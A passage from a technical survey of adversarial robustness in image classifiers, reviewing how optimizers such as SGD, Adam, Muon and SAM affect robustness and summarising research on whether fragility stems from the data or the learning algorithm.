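Removing ε does not necessarily restore the spectral bias, because Muon with a fixed number of polynomial steps can converge to a direction that maximises neither margin. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of polynomial steps logarithmically during training. If they use the polynomial above, they also use an adjustable ε.

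With logistic loss, the theorem requires a very small step size, at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for inputs of length 1. The condition for exponential loss is much milder and does not depend on ε. Neither case includes weight decay, which can stop the weights from growing without limit.

### From a norm on parameters to a norm on inputs

In a linear classifier, the weights multiply the input directly, so the norm an optimizer favours determines which attack the classifier resists. An extra layer can change which attack that is. In the network Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ, for example, gradient descent protects against sup-norm attacks instead of ℓ2 attacks. Sign descent still protects against ℓ1 attacks in this network. It keeps the largest parameter small, and an effective weight uⱼvⱼ of size c requires uⱼ or vⱼ to have size at least √c, so sign descent also keeps the largest effective weight small.

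This network is still linear in its input, but in a ReLU network different weights are active at different inputs, so no single effective weight vector determines the radius. We can still bound the radius, because in a bias-free ReLU network a perturbation of Euclidean length r changes the output by at most r times the product of the layers' spectral norms. The lowest training score divided by this product is therefore a guaranteed ℓ2 radius at every training point. An optimizer that maximises the spectral margin raises a version of this guarantee.

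The true radius can be much larger than the guarantee, so maximising the guarantee need not maximise the radius. The earlier example with 100 perpendicular points also shows how the choice of norm affects feature averaging. Two bias-free networks both score 1 on every point. The first has one neuron for each point, and the second has one neuron for the sum of the positive points and one for the sum of the negative points. With the best rescaling, ½‖θ‖² is 1 for the first network and 0.14 for the second, so gradient descent's margin problem strongly favours averaging. The product of the spectral norms is 0.1 for both, so the spectral margin favours neither, but the first network is more robust, with an ℓ2 radius of 14 instead of 10.

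### SGD and adaptive methods on seven datasets

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp without adversarial training. They used seven image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Caltech101 and Imagenette. They trained small convolutional networks on the first two and ResNet-18s on the others, for 200 epochs each. They tried a wide range of learning rates for each optimizer, chose the one with the best validation accuracy, and turned off weight decay and batch normalization. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

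| Test | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no perturbation | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, sup-norm attack, 1/255 | 53.9% | 50.6% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sup-norm attack, 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, sup-norm attack, 4/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack, 0.2 | 37.6% | 29.6% | 25.5% |
| Imagenette, no perturbation | 89.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Imagenette, sup-norm attack, 1/255 | 47.2% | 39.4% | 38.4% |
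| Imagenette, random noise, variance 0.05 | 67.2% | 29.1% | 28.3% |

SGD was the most robust in nearly every test, although RMSProp was slightly ahead in a few, such as the weakest ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-100. Momentum does not explain the difference, since adding it to SGD changed the CIFAR-10 results very little. SGD's advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 4/255, half the standard one, because all three networks failed. On Imagenette, the largest gap was under random noise, not under an attack.

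The size of the gap also depends on the training settings. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, SGD led Adam by 3 percentage points in the main experiment and by 11 when Ma and colleagues turned on batch normalization.

### Frequencies that the task does not need

Ma and colleagues trace the difference to frequencies that are irrelevant to the task. They split the training images into cosine waves and removed more than half of the waves, starting with either the highest-frequency or the lowest-energy ones. Networks trained on the reduced images were still accurate on the original test images.

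They then added random noise to the test images in one of ten frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by similar amounts for all three optimizers. The effect on networks trained with SGD fell quickly as the frequency rose, but networks trained with Adam or RMSProp remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper bands.

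A linear model suggests how this could happen. Suppose every input is a multiple of (2, 1). Gradient descent then leaves the part of the weights perpendicular to (2, 1) unchanged, as in the earlier subspace example. Sign descent changes that part too, because it turns each gradient into a multiple of (1, 1). If the target score for (2, 1) is 5 and the weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches the weights (2, 1) and sign descent reaches about (1.67, 1.67). Both fit the data exactly, but sign descent's weight vector is 5% longer and therefore more sensitive to ℓ2 perturbations.

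Ma and colleagues analyse a similar regression problem with three frequencies, one of them absent from the data. In their numerical example, the squared length of the weights was 1.146 times as large with sign descent as with gradient descent, so an attacker could cause the same error with a perturbation only 7% smaller. Sign-like steps can therefore put weight on an irrelevant frequency, but the effect in this example is far too small to account for the gaps between the image networks.

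For those networks, they multiplied bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. This product was smaller for SGD than for Adam or RMSProp on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-100 it was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, only 4% apart, although average accuracy under perturbation was 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam. The product is a loose bound and does not account for the size of the scores, which matters just as much for the radius.

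*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) analyses theoretically a learning problem designed to make adaptive methods generalise badly. It shows that SGD's solution is also more robust than the adaptive methods' solution to ℓ2 and sup-norm attacks. Because the problem was designed to disadvantage adaptive methods, the result does not show how often SGD has this advantage.

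### SAM without adversarial training

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM alone makes image classifiers more robust without reducing their ordinary accuracy. They trained ResNet-18s for 100 epochs and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, using ℓ2 perturbations of up to 32/255, or about 0.125:

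| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SAM improved accuracy under attack by up to 20 points over SGD, while adversarial training improved it by 53 points. The attacks were weaker than usual, with an ℓ2 budget one quarter of the usual 0.5 and a sup-norm budget of 1/255, one eighth of the usual size. The results therefore do not show whether SAM alone protects against attacks of standard strength.

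Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when ordinary accuracy matters more. Their CIFAR-100 results show that adversarial training with a small radius is also a strong option. Training with perturbations of 16/255 gave 74.3% accuracy without an attack and 57.9% under attack. Compared with this, SAM at ρ = 0.4 was about 4 points more accurate without an attack and 32 points less accurate under attack.

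SGD and Adam had the same weight decay in these experiments but different initial learning rates, 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam. On CIFAR-10 under a sup-norm attack of 1/255, accuracy was 20 points higher with SGD than with Adam, a much larger gap than the 3 points in Ma and colleagues' main experiment. The gain from SAM also varied with the architecture. It was 12 points for a ResNet-18 at ρ = 0.1 but about 2 points for a wider ResNet and 3 for a vision transformer.

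To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of perturbation in a single linear layer. Changing the weights W by δ changes the output by δx, and changing the input x by δ changes the output by Wδ. A network that tolerates the first change may therefore tolerate the second. They also analyse a linear classifier with one strong feature and many weak features, each shifted towards the correct class by a small amount η. Adversarial training with sup-norm radius ε multiplies the relative weight on the strong feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM with a small radius ε multiplies it by only about 1 + ⅔ε². If η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by less than 1%. The two radii measure different things, but this model gives little reason to expect a large effect from SAM.

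Flatness in the weights also differs from robustness in the inputs. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, every prediction and every robust radius stays the same, but the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights changes.

### Muon, SGD, AdamW and SAM in adversarial training

An optimizer can also be combined with adversarial training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with SGD, AdamW and Muon, and two of them with SAM. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under a sup-norm attack of 8/255, for networks trained against the same kind of attack. The results are for the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on a validation set:

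| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.6% / 45.8% | 65.2% / 39.6% | 78.0% / 43.9% | – |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 80.0% / 44.1% | 69.9% / 42.5% | 83.2% / 46.7% | 80.5% / 46.1% |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 76.0% / 41.1% | 73.4% / 42.6% | 82.1% / 46.6% | – |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 64.7% / 31.0% | 17.9% / 12.1% | 60.7% / 30.4% | 51.7% / 28.1% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 70.2% / 34.3% | 17.0% / 12.9% | 60.4% / 31.8% | – |

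Muon was 3 to 5 points better than SGD on the wide ResNets and 1 to 2 points worse on the other networks. AdamW barely trained the transformers.

Adversarial training made a far larger difference than the choice of optimizer. A ResNet-18 trained normally had 2.3% accuracy under a 100-step attack with the same budget. The adversarially trained versions reached 48.1% with SGD, 47.0% with Muon and 41.8% with AdamW. Adversarial training therefore added 39.5 points even with AdamW, while the three optimizers differed by at most about 6.

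The results do not support the pairing of optimizers with attacks from linear models either. AdamW beat SGD under an ℓ1 attack only on the ResNet-18, by 2 points, and lost on the other four networks, although its sign-like steps should help against ℓ1 attacks. This is a weak test, especially on the transformers, because AdamW's overall accuracy was low.

Yan and colleagues relate Muon's performance to a limit on the spectral norm of each weight matrix. A Muon step adds at most about the learning rate η to this norm, while weight decay λ multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, so the norm cannot exceed about 1/λ unless it starts higher. With λ = 0.0005 and an allowance for Muon's approximate singular values, the limit was about 2,200. The measured norms for all the optimizers were between about 1 and 55, so the limit had no practical effect in these runs. SGD often had the smallest norms. The ratio of the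 largest to the smallest singular value in each layer of the ResNet-18 is more informative. It stayed near 5 for Muon and was similar for SGD, but rose to about 50 for AdamW within 30 epochs. The higher ratio correlates with AdamW's lower robustness, but this correlation does not show that the ratio is the cause.

Comparing best checkpoints also hides robust overfitting. By the end of training, Muon's accuracy under attack on ViT-B had fallen from 30.4% to 19.9%, while SAM's had risen slightly to 28.5%. On the smaller wide ResNet, SAM finished at 46.2%, Muon at 43.8% and SGD at 37.2%. SAM therefore kept its robustness better, but it requires a second gradient computation per step.

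Yan and colleagues kept the training attack and its budget the same in each comparison, but their learning rates are less clear. They list an initial rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks and 0.001 for transformers, with separate settings only to stabilise AdamW. At a rate of 1.0, AdamW would change each weight by about 1 per step, far more than the size of a typical weight, so either AdamW had an unsuitable rate or the paper omits the one it used. For the smaller wide ResNet, the AutoAttack results match those from the single attack used in the main experiments to two decimal places. AutoAttack combines several attacks and usually lowers accuracy further, so these figures may not be an independent check.

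Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a mixture of sup-norm and ℓ1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. Accuracy under the sup-norm attack was 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. The initial learning rate was 1.0 for SGD and 0.0001 for the other two. Yan and colleagues think Muon needs more careful tuning at this scale and do not treat its lower score as conclusive.

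## Is the data or the learning algorithm to blame? Experiments that separate them

Changing the optimizer does little to make image networks more robust, possibly because their fragility comes mainly from the data. On this view, images contain patterns that predict the class of new images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and any model trained only for accuracy will use them. The opposing view is that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but training fails to find it.

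Researchers can test whether the data or the learning algorithm is responsible by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If the data are responsible, ordinary training should produce robust networks once the fragile patterns are removed. If the learning algorithm is responsible, a different algorithm should produce a robust model from the same data.

### Training on adversarial examples with the wrong labels

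Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best-known case that the data is to blame. They call a function of the input a useful feature if its value correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every input, and non-robust otherwise.

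"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" looked for non-robust features in CIFAR-10 by perturbing each training image until a normally trained network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabeling it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "frog", which looks like a mistake to a person. The paper then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. With random target classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

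In a second version, every class had a fixed target, so all the dogs were labeled "frog". A network that relied on what people can see would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The network trained on this data still reached 43.7% test accuracy, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that perturbations can also contain faint traces of robust features. He estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. They cannot easily explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

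Ilyas and colleagues also changed the data while keeping ordinary training. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the two produced matching activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The new images therefore contained mainly the features that this network used. Networks trained on them in the ordinary way were accurate and fairly robust on the original test images. When the researchers used a normally trained network to create the images instead, the resulting classifiers had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network from suitable data, although creating those data here required an adversarially trained network.

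### Why useful perturbations do not settle the question

The relabelling experiment shows that fragile patterns predict the class, but not that an accurate classifier has to use them. In the earlier example with 100 perpendicular points, for instance, the linear classifier that adds the positive points and subtracts the negative ones withstands perturbations only up to an ℓ2 length of 10, while a two-layer network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

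Suppose we attack the linear classifier with perturbations of length 20, which change every correct-class score from 1 to −1, and give each point the opposite label. Let S be the positive points minus the negative ones, added up. The attack changes a point x with label y to x − 0.02yS, and its new label is −y. Adding up the new points multiplied by their new labels gives

−S + 100 × 0.02 S = S.

This original classifier is also the ℓ2 max-margin classifier for the relabelled points, so gradient descent on them converges to its direction. It labels all the original points correctly, although every label in the relabelled training set was wrong. The perturbations contain real class features, but a far more robust classifier exists for the same data, and the cluster theorems show that gradient flow does not find it. A positive result in the relabelling experiment is therefore compatible with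 blaming either the data or the learning algorithm.

Ilyas and colleagues also assume that a classifier will use any signal that improves its accuracy. The paired-image experiment is a counterexample, because the networks did not use the CIFAR pictures, even though the pictures predicted the class well.

### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool a network without containing anything another network can use. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten others with different starting weights. Each step of his attack pushed the first network towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the correct class. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, using these perturbations and ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD):

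| Measurement on CIFAR-10 | PGD, sup-norm | Nakkiran's attack, sup-norm | PGD, ℓ2 | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Attack succeeds on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on relabelled images gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| The same network gives the shifted class | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

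With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned from the visible content and gave ordinary images the shifted labels. With PGD perturbations, it learned from both the perturbations and the visible content. Under the sup-norm attack, the visible content had the larger effect.

The two experiments show that a single network is vulnerable to both kinds of perturbation on the same images. Some perturbations follow patterns that many networks learn from the data, and others work only on the network they were designed for. The frozen weights described earlier could produce the second kind because they differ from network to network, but Nakkiran did not test where his perturbations come from.

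Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, a point they had also made in a footnote to their original paper. They argue that fixing every other weakness would still leave the fragile features in the data. They also note that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since perturbations that don't fool other networks are also no use for training them.

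### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also designed a dataset with no fragile pattern for a network to learn. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and its pixels are either all 1 (white) or all −1 (black), plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels still identifies the colour correctly if each pixel changes by less than 0.9.

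He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so it became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers tilted for a similar reason when they were trained to separate images of pure noise.

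Fitting the wrong labels does not require a radius as small as 0.01. Two random white images almost always differ by more than 0.18 at some pixel, so a classifier could go by colour everywhere except within 0.09 of each mislabelled training image. It would fit every label and still withstand changes of about 0.09 on nearly all new images, nine times what defeats the ResNet. Most of the fragility therefore comes from how the network fits the wrong labels. This construction shows that such a function exists, but not that a ResNet-18 could represent it.

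### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

In other datasets, a classifier has to be fragile to reach the highest possible accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with normal distributions that have opposite means and the same variances. Suppose the first coordinate has mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and standard deviation 0.3. The second coordinate has mean +0.01 or −0.01 and standard deviation 0.002. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so the second coordinate gets 225 times the weight of the first. Its error rate is about one in a billion, but its boundary is only 0.014 from each class mean. Using the first coordinate alone increases this distance to 1 and the error rate to 0.043%.

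The second coordinate is fragile only because a change of 0.01 is equally small in every direction under the attacker's norm. Measured in standard deviations, the same change is 150 times as large in the second coordinate as in the first. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the extra loss under their ℓ2 attack is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions. In their model, the fragility comes from a mismatch between the attack's norm and how the data's variance is distributed across directions.

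Differences in variance between the classes can have the same effect. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) proves that if one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other class varies in every direction, nearly all points of the first class lie very close to the optimal boundary. For example, suppose two one-dimensional classes have mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.001 and 1. The optimal classifier assigns a point to the narrow class only if it is within about 0.0037 of zero, which misclassifies 0.3% of the wide class. Moving the boundary out to 0.1 would protect the narrow class against larger changes but misclassify 8% of the wide class.

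### Realistic faces with a known optimal classifier

For real photographs, nobody knows the probability distribution of each class, so the most accurate classifier can't be calculated. Richardson and Weiss avoided this problem by fitting a model to real images and drawing new images from it. They modelled each class as a mixture of many normal distributions, each with large variance in a few directions and little in the rest. The samples look like slightly blurred faces or handwritten digits. They created 12 datasets of faces, for tasks such as classifying a face as smiling or not smiling, and three of digits.

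They prove that the optimal classifier is robust if all these distributions have the same small variance outside their main directions and equal spreads along them. As the small variance approaches zero, the classifier assigns each image to the nearest subspace. It then withstands any perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between subspaces of opposite classes, however many pixels the images have.

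Richardson and Weiss adjusted the datasets to approximate this symmetric case. When the task was to tell male from female faces, fooling the optimal classifier took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.3, which visibly changed the face. They then made an asymmetric version by adding one widely spread distribution to each class. The average perturbation needed fell to 0.9, a change people can hardly see.

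On the symmetric datasets, a robust and accurate classifier exists by design. Convolutional networks trained on all 15 were accurate but fragile. For the smiling task, the average perturbations were:

| Classifier | Average ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

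A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel classifies an image by its distances to selected training images. It was trained on the same data as the convolutional network and was much more robust, so the data did not make fragility inevitable. The linear support vector machine also maximizes an ℓ2 margin, but no linear classifier can represent the curved boundary that these data require.

The convolutional networks did not become noticeably more robust with more layers, more filters or up to a million training images. Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness. Only one setting produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the kernel machine.

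These results rule out the data as the sole cause, but they do not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the kernel machine differs from the convolutional network in its architecture, loss, regularization and optimizer. Richardson and Weiss also did not prove that their networks could represent the optimal classifier. This is less of a concern in a simpler test, where they added random noise to two face images, one for each class. The optimal classifier is then a plane halfway between the faces, which a network can easily represent, but a convolutional network was still fragile on this task.

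Tests on real images are less conclusive. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the kernel machine was again the most robust, but its accuracy was on average 7% lower than the convolutional network's. It is therefore unclear whether any classifier could match both the network's accuracy and the kernel machine's robustness on these images.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a task with a simple perfect solution. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. Any sphere between them separates the classes.

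A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on this sphere were 1.25 apart.

The distance of 0.18 is the distance to a real error on the spheres, not the robust radius. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so even a perfect classifier changes its prediction within 0.15 of some points if the attacker can leave the sphere. However, a perfect classifier makes no mistakes on the spheres themselves.

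A simpler network shows how the errors arise. It squares its hidden responses and puts the decision boundary where Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Gilmer and colleagues obtained such a perfect network when they trained on unlimited data. When they trained on a million examples, they again found no errors in 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range.

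The network can be this accurate because a typical point has its length spread over all the coordinates, so only the average coefficient matters. Suppose half the αᵢ are 0.5 and half are 1.1. Every coefficient is wrong, but for a random point on the inner sphere the sum is about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so random errors are extremely rare. Moving a typical point 0.36 along the sphere, towards the coordinates with large coefficients, produces an error. If the attacker can leave the sphere, the distance to the boundary is about 0.11, only slightly less than the 0.12 for a perfect network with every αᵢ equal to 0.8.

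Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points on it, however it was trained. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.1. Three different architectures came close to the largest distance their error rates allowed, so given those error rates, their fragility on this dataset comes from geometry.

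Training still affects the error rate. Starting from a perfect squared network, ordinary training reduced the average loss but pushed coefficients out of the allowed range, and the attack found errors again after 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that learns a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Nearest neighbours would be robust on well-separated clusters, but it fails on the spheres because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to inner points than to each other.

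The geometric limit matters much less for MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate alone does not explain its fragility.

### What the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist

The spheres are an extreme case because each class is spread evenly in every direction. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are far less spread out. Suppose the inputs have n dimensions, and a classifier gives the correct label with probability at least 1 − δ under every ℓ2 perturbation of size up to ε. Then, for at least one class, a fraction of at least 1 − δ of the examples must lie in a region of volume at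 most C e^(−nε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class.

An example that withstands all these perturbations must lie at least ε inside the region for its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, for instance, only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume is at least 0.1 from the surface, and nearly all the robustly classified examples must lie in that part.

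Such concentration is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own small region and the regions stay apart when each is expanded by 2ε. They construct the classifier by assigning each region and its surroundings to that region's class. They give no general method for finding the regions from training examples, so a robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn.

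Pal and colleagues take people's ability to recognise photographs despite small perturbations as evidence that natural images are concentrated in small regions of the input space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* similarly argues that theorems about unavoidable fragility are inconclusive when the data occupy small regions, and tests whether natural images do. An earlier study, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), used samples to estimate how far such theorems apply to real datasets, and concluded that high-dimensional geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

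### Storing more features than a layer has dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples come from superposition, which depends on the data, the size of the network and the training objective. A layer with 20 neurons can represent at most 20 features in perpendicular directions. If only a few features are present in any one input, the layer can represent many more in superposition, by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlaps cause little trouble on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once.

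Gorton and Lewis tested this idea in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. If the 100 feature directions have length 1 and spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, a perturbation of length 1 can change the signal for one feature by √5, or about 2.24. If the directions didn't overlap, it could change the signal by only 1.

Gorton and Lewis kept the architecture and training method fixed and varied how often each feature was present. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. One exception was that vulnerability temporarily fell when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the data also changed the inputs used for testing, although the researchers argue that this should have made the effect look smaller.

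With the data kept fixed, adding adversarial training reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduced this result in similar networks and found that adversarially trained networks drop more features than ordinary ones. In these experiments, the networks therefore became more robust but represented less of the input.

The evidence from larger networks is indirect, because researchers cannot yet control the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's responses as combinations of a few learned features, on ResNet-18s. The autoencoders reconstructed the responses more accurately when the ResNet-18 had been adversarially trained, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, an image attacked with PGD activated 351 of these features on average, compared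 with 126 for a clean image.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training can reduce or increase the number of features a network represents, and that the effect shifts towards an increase as the network's capacity grows. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of features in the early layers and greatly increased it in the deeper layers, and this pattern weakened in narrower networks. So a network with enough capacity may become robust without giving up features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also studies overlap between features as a source of vulnerability.

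Superposition is hard to attribute to the data or the learning algorithm alone. The data determine how rarely each feature appears, the architecture limits the number of dimensions, and storing extra features lowers the ordinary loss because it averages over inputs on which those features seldom interfere. Superposition also cannot explain the cluster theorems, where a network is fragile even when it has enough neurons and dimensions to keep every feature separate.

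Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They suggest that adversarial perturbations contain overlapping combinations of features useful to the network, so a new network can learn from them. These features need not be fragile in the data, because their overlap inside the network can make them easy to attack.

### One method, two datasets and two norms

Whether a training method produces fragile classifiers depends on the data and on the norm of the attack. The earlier linear example, with one coordinate of size 1 and 10,000 of size 0.02, illustrates this if we compare it with a second dataset in which all 10,001 coordinates have size 0.02. The negative examples are again the mirror images of the positive ones, and the weights start at zero:

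| Data | Attack norm | Radius from gradient descent | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large coordinate, the rest small | sup-norm | 0.025 | 1 |
| One large coordinate, the rest small | ℓ2 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| All coordinates small | sup-norm | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All coordinates small | ℓ2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Gradient descent achieves almost the same sup-norm radius on both datasets. On the first, coordinate descent achieves a far larger radius, so the training method is responsible. On the second, no method could do better. Changing only the attack norm makes gradient descent optimal on the first dataset too.

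Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, even though they argue that the data is to blame. Many classifiers are perfectly accurate on one of their constructed datasets. Training with ordinary losses produces a fragile one, while adversarial training produces one that is also perfectly robust. The dataset contains a fragile pattern, and the training method determines whether the classifier depends on it.

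Some experiments can show what caused a particular change in robustness. For example, *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* finds that a polynomial ReLU improves robustness on the same data, so the data cannot explain the improvement. But the polynomial ReLU might not help on data without separate clusters, so the result does not show that the activation function causes a fixed share of fragility on all data.

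The last column of the table can't be filled in for real photographs. Human vision suggests that the largest possible radius is well above what ordinary networks achieve, but people are less accurate than the best networks on some tasks, and nobody has calculated how much robustness is possible at a network's level of accuracy. Without that number, an experiment can show that one training method produces more robust networks than another on the same images, but not how much of the remaining fragility a better method could remove.
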